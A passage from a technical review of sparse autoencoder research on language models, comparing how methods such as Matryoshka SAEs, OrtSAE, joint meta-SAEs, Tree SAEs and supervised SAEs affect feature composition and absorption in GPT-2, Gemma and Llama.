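They then approximate the activation for a prompt as the overall mean plus one vector for each of the three attributes. This supervised dictionary resembles an SAE's, except that the labels determine which vectors are active. They built such dictionaries from 20,000 prompts for the attention heads involved in the task. (Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens.)

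The edit that changes the indirect object from Mary to another name subtracts one vector and adds another. It counts as successful if GPT-2 then predicts the same next word as it does when the activation from a real prompt with the new name is inserted. The comparable edit with an SAE may remove one latent and add one.

A dictionary with one latent for every combination of the three attributes could pass this test by replacing the whole activation. It would need about 100,000 latents, far more than the SAEs had. To catch this and milder forms of the problem, Makelov and colleagues also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If changing one name requires removing nearly all of the reconstruction, the dictionary hasn't separated the attributes.

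Ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on prompts from the task, reconstructed the activations well enough for GPT-2 to perform the task. But edits made with them were much worse than edits made with the supervised dictionary, and changing more latents helped only a little. SAEs trained on general web text did worse at both reconstruction and editing. TopK and gated SAEs, two newer designs, came close to the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs determine separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

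The best TopK results depended partly on the labels, because the researchers set $k$ to 3, the number of attributes. They also tested TopK SAEs with $k$ of 32 or 64 on a small model trained on children's stories. These SAEs learned from the model's general training text, and changing as many as eight latents did not match the full effect of a supervised edit. The size of $k$ may explain part of this gap, but the model, the task and the training text also differed.

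### Names combined with positions

In this task, the closest counterpart to "blue square" is a latent for "Mary is the indirect object and comes first". Makelov and colleagues show that such pairs can reproduce any reconstruction made from separate attributes. Each pair's vector consists of the name's vector plus half of the position's vector:

$$u_{\text{Mary, first}} = u_{\text{Mary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{first}}.$$

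Adding the matching vector for the subject gives both names and the full position. Two active vectors replace three, so L0 falls from 3 to 2. If the three original vectors are perpendicular and equally long, L1 falls from 3 to about 2.24. With $n$ names, the pairs need $4n$ latents, while the separate attributes need $2n + 2$. The data set has 216 names, so 864 latents would be enough, and the L1-trained SAEs had 1,024. (The comparisons of L1 and dictionary size are this report's own calculations.) The sparsity penalty therefore favours combining names with positions, and the dictionary is large enough to hold the combinations.

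The researchers also checked whether GPT-2 represents a name and its position as more than the sum of the two attributes. They fitted a second supervised dictionary in which each pair of a name and a position had its own unconstrained vector. The reconstructions from the separate attributes accounted for 91% to 100% of the variance in this dictionary's reconstructions, depending on the type of attention head and activation. This agreement is trivial where the network stores only one of the attributes, but it was also high where the network stores both. If GPT-2 had a substantial feature for "Mary, first", the second dictionary should have captured something that the first one missed. A latent for this pair would therefore be a composition that the SAE introduced.

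The SAEs' actual latents don't fit this picture neatly. Makelov and colleagues report that their SAEs represented names most like a dictionary of latents for small, overlapping groups of names. Such a latent responds to any name in its group, so it is polysemantic rather than composed. The SAEs often split position, which has only two values, into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. Different training runs and data sets produced similar splits, so chance alone doesn't explain them.

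An attribute can also lack latents because another attribute is stronger. In one attention head that stores both names, the best SAE settings produced a reasonably accurate latent (an F1 of at least 0.5) for 85% of the indirect-object names but only 10% of the subject names. The indirect-object vectors were slightly longer, and artificially shrinking them led the SAEs to find more of the subject names. A missing latent therefore does not prove that the concept has merged with another.

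### Detecting absorption with first letters

*A is for Absorption* uses an unambiguous label, the first letter of a word. Each prompt gives Gemma-2-2B a few example words with their first letters, then a new word for which the model must supply the first letter. A linear probe for each letter shows whether the activation vector contains this information. The main tests cover hundreds of public SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

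One of these SAEs has a latent that detects words starting with S well (F1 of 0.81), but it does not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the S latent is on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

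An ablation experiment, in which researchers set a latent's activation to zero, showed that Gemma relies on this contribution. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing what was left no longer had a significant effect.

To count such cases automatically, the researchers use the following procedure:

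1. Find the latents that track a letter. The group can include several latents if each one raises F1 by more than 0.03, which allows for ordinary splits such as uppercase and lowercase L.
2. Collect the words for which the probe recognizes the letter but none of these latents is active.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

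The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on fewer layers of other models. The rate rose with SAE width. In contrast, Peng and colleagues' general letter latents recovered in their widest dictionaries, but those dictionaries also had a higher $k$.

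The procedure misses cases in which several latents share the letter's direction or the general latent is still weakly active, so the researchers consider it conservative. It could also count too many cases. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma-2-2B's activations, more than one in ten random directions would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe (an original estimate), so the procedure has to rely mainly on the ablation effect to identify real cases. But removing a latent that identifies a word could impair spelling even if the latent doesn't contain a general "starts with S" direction. The detailed experiment on "short" ruled this out by removing the probe's direction, a step the automatic count doesn't include.

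### Composition within a hierarchy

The proof in the appendix of *A is for Absorption* shows why a latent for "short" would take over the letter's direction. Let $p_{10}$ be the share of inputs with only the general feature and $p_{11}$ the share with both the general and the specific feature, each with strength 1. The proof adds an amount $\delta$ of the general direction to the specific latent and reduces the general latent's activation by the same amount when both features are present. The reconstruction remains perfect, while the average L1 becomes

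$$(2 - \delta)\,p_{11} + p_{10}.$$

This falls steadily until $\delta$ reaches 1, where the general latent is inactive whenever the specific feature is present. The proof allows the specific latent's decoder vector to grow longer. If its length is fixed at one, the first term becomes $(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2})\,p_{11}$, which also falls until $\delta = 1$.

The "short" latent isn't strictly a composition of "short" and "starts with S", because the word never occurs without its first letter. But "short" has other general attributes, such as being an adjective and describing size. A word can start with S without being an adjective, and vice versa. If the latent has absorbed both the "starts with S" and "adjective" directions, it combines two features that can occur separately, as "blue square" does. The researchers suspect that it has absorbed other concepts related to the word, although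 they tested only the letter. In the extreme case, a latent for a single word would represent every attribute the word implies, and the general latents would not activate on that word.

Another toy experiment shows that partial merging doesn't require a strict hierarchy. The rarer of two features occurred with the common one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The common feature's latent had an activation of 1.00 when that feature occurred alone, but only 0.67 when both were present, because the rarer feature's latent included part of the common feature's direction.

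### Human labels and the network's own features

All these tests assume that the labels describe how the network divides up its information. Computing a supervised vector for a label doesn't prove this. Makelov and colleagues show that, with enough data, an attribute's vectors differ from zero whenever a linear probe can predict the attribute. The same holds for combinations of attributes, so researchers could compute a nonzero vector for almost any category they can name.

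In their own experiments, the vectors approximated the model's behavior poorly when each prompt was described by its first, second and third name instead of by IO, S and Pos. Adding the gender of the names brought no benefit. They had good reason to prefer IO, S and Pos, since earlier interventions on GPT-2 had shown that the network uses this information to choose the answer.

There is less evidence of this kind for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Accurate probes show that the information is available. But if the network also had a separate feature for past-tense passives, a latent that matched it exactly would lower the disentanglement score. A comparison like the one for names and positions could check for such features.

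## Experiments that change how the dictionary is trained

If the training objective causes composed latents, changing it should reduce their number. Several groups have changed SAE training to address a suspected cause, so their results also test whether they identified the cause correctly. The test works only if the metric used is sensitive to composed latents and the SAE still reconstructs the activations about as well as before.

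### What the scores measure

Since nobody knows the underlying features of a language model, the studies rely on four indirect scores:

- The average maximum cosine takes each latent's similarity to the closest other decoder direction and averages it over the dictionary.
- The composition rate is the share of the decoder directions' variance that a meta-SAE explains, as in the work of Leask and colleagues.
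- Co-occurrence is the average absolute value of φ, the correlation between two latents when each counts only as on or off.
- A fuzzing score measures whether a language model can use a latent's description to tell a genuine example from an altered one. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing.

A larger version of the colored shapes shows how three of these scores behave. Suppose 100 colors and 100 shapes have perpendicular directions, and all pairings are equally common. One dictionary has 200 separate latents and another has 10,000 pair latents. (The values are original calculations.)

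| Score | Separate latents | Pair latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average maximum cosine | 0 | 0.5 |
| Composition rate, with a meta-SAE a quarter the size of the dictionary | 25% | 100% |
| Average absolute φ | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

The first two scores are higher for the composed dictionary, as they should be. The meta-SAE explains 25% of the separate latents just by copying 50 of the 200 directions, so a rate near 25% is a floor and doesn't indicate composition. The co-occurrence score is lower for the composed dictionary when it should be higher, because merging two features that often appear together removes two latents that were often active together. The fuzzing score should hardly change, since "blue square" is as easy to describe as "blue".

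A weakness of both the cosine and the composition rate is that they also rise with absorption, because a "Lily" latent that contains "female name" overlaps with the general latent. They also rise if the network's own features have overlapping directions.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute splitting, absorption and composition to a sparsity objective that treats all latents alike. In a wide dictionary, this objective rewards specific latents for replacing general ones. Their remedy, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. With nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

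$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \Big\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2,$$

plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped activating. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on.

The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same activation value at every level. This protects general latents from absorption. Suppose a "female name" latent is among the first 2,048 and a "Lily" latent comes later. If the general latent doesn't activate on "Lily", the full dictionary can still reconstruct the input, but the smaller dictionaries miss the "female name" part. Absorption therefore adds to the error at every level that lacks the "Lily" latent.

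The same reasoning applies to "blue" and "square" if both come early and "blue square" comes late. Replacing the two latents with a single "blue square" latent would leave one fewer active, but the smaller dictionaries would then have no latent for either the color or the shape. A small first level also has too few latents to cover every pairing. But 34,816 of the 65,536 latents belong only to the largest dictionary, and the ordinary objective governs how they divide up the features. Rare features that first get latents there could still merge.

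Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) argue in *OrtSAE* that the small levels are narrow dictionaries and so suffer from feature hedging, the mixing of correlated features.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the nested loss on synthetic features arranged in a tree, using SAEs with 20 latents. The ordinary SAE's parent latents did not activate when a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered both parent and child features. This toy model was built to produce absorption, so it provides no evidence about independent features like color and shape.

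On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. For composition, Bussmann and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE had a substantially lower average maximum cosine similarity and that a check with meta-SAEs gave a consistent result.

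### Penalizing similar directions

Korznikov and colleagues start from the overlap itself. A "red square" latent is more similar to "red" and to "square" than these are to each other, so they penalize high similarity between decoder directions. At each training step they divide the latents at random into $K$ chunks $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and add the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{i \in C_k} \Big( \max_{j \in C_k,\, j \ne i} \cos(d_i, d_j) \Big)^2$$

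to the BatchTopK loss, with a weight of 0.25. Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another at every step would take too long. With eight chunks, any two latents meet on about one step in eight.

The team trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three other designs. The table gives the results for layer 20 of each model, with 70 active latents per token.

| SAE | Model | Variance explained | Average maximum cosine | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
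|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Gemma | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | Gemma | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | Gemma | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | Gemma | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| ReLU | Llama | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.490 |
| BatchTopK | Llama | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Matryoshka | Llama | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| OrtSAE | Llama | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

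OrtSAE's composition rate is about 31% lower than BatchTopK's in both models, and it explains 0.7 percentage points less variance. In layer 12 of Gemma, where the main experiments were run, the reduction was 15%. These percentages may understate the effect, because the meta-SAEs had a quarter as many latents as the dictionaries and could have reached a rate of about 0.25 by copying latents. After subtracting 0.25, the rate falls from 0.24 to 0.09 in Gemma's layer 20.

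The low cosine similarity is expected, since OrtSAE is trained to reduce it. The low composition rate isn't independent evidence either, because directions that hardly overlap have little shared structure for a meta-SAE to capture. Matryoshka SAEs provide better evidence, because their composition rate is almost as low even though their loss has no term for the angles between latents.

The two composition scores can rank SAEs differently. On Llama, the ReLU SAE has a much higher average maximum cosine than the BatchTopK SAE but a lower composition rate. The composition rate measures something besides first-letter absorption, since OrtSAE's absorption rate on Gemma is six times the Matryoshka SAE's but their composition rates are nearly equal. Still, the main example from Korznikov and colleagues looks like absorption. In it, a BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" breaks down into two OrtSAE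 latents, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general.

It is less clear that the separated directions are closer to the network's own. Their average maximum cosine was close to that of a randomly initialized dictionary, but a network might well represent Einstein with a direction near those of other scientists. The small loss in reconstruction means that the activations are about equally compatible with either dictionary. It doesn't show which dictionary is right, and in *Sparse but Wrong* the correct dictionary had the higher error when L0 was too low.

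### Why the penalty failed in the toy model

The cosine penalties that Anders, Neo and colleagues tried could not favor the right dictionary, because in their plane the angles between separate latents were the same as the angles between pair latents. The angles differ when the features have perpendicular directions in a larger space. The pair latents "blue square" and "blue circle" then have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a color. If OrtSAE's penalty compares all latents at once, it is 0.25 for the pair dictionary and zero for the separate one (an original calculation).

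The form of OrtSAE's penalty also helps. It uses each latent's maximum cosine similarity with other latents, whereas Anders, Neo and colleagues averaged over all pairs. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, a single neighbor with a cosine of 0.7 would add only about 0.00001 to a latent's average, but it would determine the maximum. Because OrtSAE uses the signed cosine, it also doesn't discourage opposite directions, which a network may use.

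The penalty should break up families of combinations that share a feature, such as all the "blue" pairings, but it could leave an isolated pair intact. If an SAE merges two features and no other latent contains either of them, the merged latent has no close neighbor for the penalty to act on.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead penalizes the squared overlaps of all pairs of decoder directions in a TopK SAE. With more unit-length directions than dimensions, this sum is smallest whenever the directions cover the space evenly, even if they are several copies of the same perpendicular axes. The penalty alone can't rule out duplicates, so the reconstruction loss has to. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies a related penalty to the encoder direction of one general latent and the decoder direction of another. This penalty was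 meant to encourage composition in the desirable sense, but the benefit the paper reports is fewer unused latents.

### Penalizing directions that decompose

Two directions can be far apart and still consist of parts that many other latents share. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, targets this case by training a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE. Let $\hat d_i$ be the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction $d_i$. The meta-SAE minimizes

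$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert d_i - \hat d_i \rVert_2^2,$$

while the main SAE minimizes its usual loss plus a penalty for directions that are easy to reconstruct:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left( -\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i \rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2} \right).$$

Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE. The main SAE moves its directions away from their current reconstructions, and the meta-SAE then adapts to the new directions.

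With 100 colors and 100 shapes, this penalty favors the right dictionary, which has a separate direction for each color and each shape. Levinson used a meta-SAE with 9% as many latents as the dictionary. At that ratio, a meta-SAE can rebuild a dictionary of all 10,000 color-shape pairs from 200 parts, so the average of the exponential is 1. If the dictionary instead has the 200 separate directions, the meta-SAE can copy only 18 of them, so the average is about 0.4 for $\sigma^2 = 1$ (an original calculation).

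Getting from one dictionary to the other may be harder. The gradient is zero for a direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly, so the penalty mainly affects directions that partly decompose. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a latent represents a combination or a part. If many latents contain "blue", the meta-SAE will learn the blue direction, and a latent for "blue" alone will then have the highest possible penalty. Its gradient is zero only while the match is exact, and after any small deviation the penalty pushes the latent further from "blue".

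Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, using an SAE with 20,480 latents, 64 of them active on average, and a meta-SAE with 1,800 latents. Compared with an SAE trained alone, the best of nine settings lowered average absolute φ by 7.5% and raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone.

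The reduction in co-occurrence is less certain than the 7.5% figure suggests. That figure uses a baseline of 0.00227, but the four ordinary SAEs that Levinson trained to measure random variation averaged 0.00215 and hardly differed from one another. Compared with those four, the reduction would be only about 2%, unless the conditions differed. At the strongest penalty weight, co-occurrence rose by about 3% instead of falling further. Merging features can also lower φ, so even a solid reduction wouldn't show that the SAE had fewer composed latents.

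The average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher. Levinson chose the setting by co-occurrence and reconstruction, so the fuzzing score is a separate check. On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the score by 8.6%, but those SAEs had not finished training and the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed.

The examples suggest that the method addresses a different problem from "blue square". One ordinary latent responded to the word "cookies" in both recipes and web technology, and joint training produced a separate latent for each sense. Other examples divide the uses of "too", "let" and "flash". The original "cookies" latent is polysemantic, and Till and Leask and colleagues would describe a replacement such as "cookies in a web context" as combining a word with a context. Separating word senses may well be useful, but it moves the dictionary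 toward narrower latents. The new latents also weren't always easier to describe. The original "too" latent had a fuzzing score of 0.727, and the two latents that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174.

Levinson did not train a new meta-SAE on the finished dictionary. Doing so would have shown whether the directions had become harder to decompose in general or only for one particular meta-SAE.

### Tying specific latents to general ones

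Cao and colleagues build the relation between general and specific latents into the architecture. Their Tree SAE arranges latents in layers and assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent at all. A child's activation counts only if its parent is active:

$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if the parent is active or } i \text{ has no parent,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

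The "Lily" latent can be active only when its parent, "female name", is also active, so the SAE can't reduce the number of active latents by turning off the general one. The loss adds up the errors of the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically reassigns children that never activate to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

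The tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and between 32 and 80 active latents per token. Cao and colleagues measured composition by the average maximum cosine. Tree SAEs scored much lower than TopK SAEs but slightly higher than Matryoshka SAEs. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both use cumulative reconstruction, so tying children to parents brought no visible further reduction at this size, although it did lower the score in a dictionary of 6,144 latents. Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the other two, but more of their latents never activated.

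A tree doesn't naturally represent independent attributes. If "square" became a child of "blue", it could respond only to blue squares, and every other color would need its own "square" child. These children might all have the pure "square" direction, so their decoder directions would look like those of a single attribute, even though each child would activate only for one color-shape pair. The SAE can avoid this by giving neither color nor shape a parent, but then the tree doesn't help to separate them.

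Most of the evidence for Tree SAEs concerns whether parent and child latents represent related concepts. Earlier methods paired two latents if the parent was nearly always active when the child was. Cao and colleagues found that this rule paired a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", with one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words. They therefore trained a probe to find the child concept's direction and required both latents to be among the five closest to it. Tree SAEs had far more pairs that met this requirement. Peng and colleagues also used joint activation to identify parent-child pairs, so their count for their widest dictionary may include unrelated latents.

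The comparison included the matching pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). As in *SynthSAEBench*, it had the best reconstruction but poor latents, with more absorption and more similar decoder directions than TopK.

### Fixing the concepts in advance

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) chose the concepts themselves instead of having an SAE discover them. They wrote about 1,500 image prompts from a list of attributes, such as hair color, eye color, pose and setting, and computed their embeddings with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each concept has its own block of ten numbers, which are zero in every prompt without the concept. They trained these numbers and a decoder that turns them into an embedding, without an encoder or a sparsity penalty.

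A concept's ten numbers are the same in every prompt that contains it, so the concept always adds the same vector to the reconstruction. The method is a linear regression of the embeddings on the concepts present. In this version, a larger block can't improve the fit, because it still gives each concept only one vector, though El Harzli and colleagues expect larger blocks to separate concepts more finely.

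Fixing the list of concepts rules out a "blond hair and blue eyes" latent unless someone lists that combination, but it doesn't guarantee that each vector will represent only its own concept. If guns appear mostly in outdoor prompts and the list has no concept for being outdoors, the gun vector will include some of the outdoor direction. Two listed concepts that always occur together would still be impossible to separate, as in an ordinary SAE.

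To test new combinations, El Harzli and colleagues took prompts about a brown-haired girl with blue eyes, for example on horseback, and replaced the vector for brown hair with the one for blond hair. The training prompts included a blond, blue-eyed character in a car but not in these situations, so the new element was the combination of hair, eyes and setting. The hair color changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images the researchers inspected, although other parts of the image sometimes changed as well.

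They say hair color may be an easy case and call the results preliminary. They didn't run an ordinary SAE on the same edits, so the experiment can't show how much the supervision helped. The method also can't discover new concepts, which is the usual reason for training an SAE, because it can represent only concepts that someone has already labelled. It also can't be used to test whether the model has its own feature for a combination, as Makelov and colleagues did in GPT-2.

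### The five methods side by side

| Method | Assumed cause | Composition measure | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Specific latents can replace general ones | Average maximum cosine, composition rate | Composition rate of 0.349, compared with 0.490 for BatchTopK (Gemma, layer 20) | 2 to 5 points of explained variance, 50% more training time |
| OrtSAE | Nothing discourages overlapping directions | Average maximum cosine, composition rate | Composition rate of 0.340, compared with 0.490 (Gemma, layer 20) | 0.7 points of explained variance |
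| Joint meta-SAE | Nothing discourages directions made of shared parts | Co-occurrence, fuzzing | 7.5% less co-occurrence, 7.6% higher fuzzing score | 9.3% more reconstruction error |
| Tree SAE | The SAE ignores relations between features | Average maximum cosine | Lower than TopK, slightly higher than Matryoshka | More unused latents |
| Supervised SAE | Nothing ties latents to human concepts | Inspection of edited images | Correct hair color in more than 50 images | Labels for every concept, no discovery |

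Two quite different changes, the nested loss and the orthogonality penalty, lowered the composition rate by similar amounts, so decomposable directions are unlikely to be an unavoidable result of sparse training. The experiments provide less evidence about why such directions arise, because neither the cosine nor the composition rate distinguishes "blue square" from an absorbed "Lily". In the Matryoshka and Tree SAE studies, all the tests that use human labels and directly target a dictionary failure concern splitting or absorption of first-letter features.

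A shortage of active latents could also be the underlying cause, as Peng and colleagues and *Sparse but Wrong* argue. Korznikov and colleagues trained their main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 25 to 130, below the roughly 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* estimated for narrower SAEs. If L0 was too low, their penalty may have counteracted the mixing without removing its cause. Researchers could check this by applying the meta-SAE test proposed for GPT-2 to BatchTopK SAEs and OrtSAEs at L0 values from 70 to 400. If low L0 is the cause, the gap between the two designs should close as L0 rises. Researchers could then run both designs on the labelled sentences of Mueller and colleagues, with two concepts strongly correlated, to see whether any latent responds only when both concepts are present.
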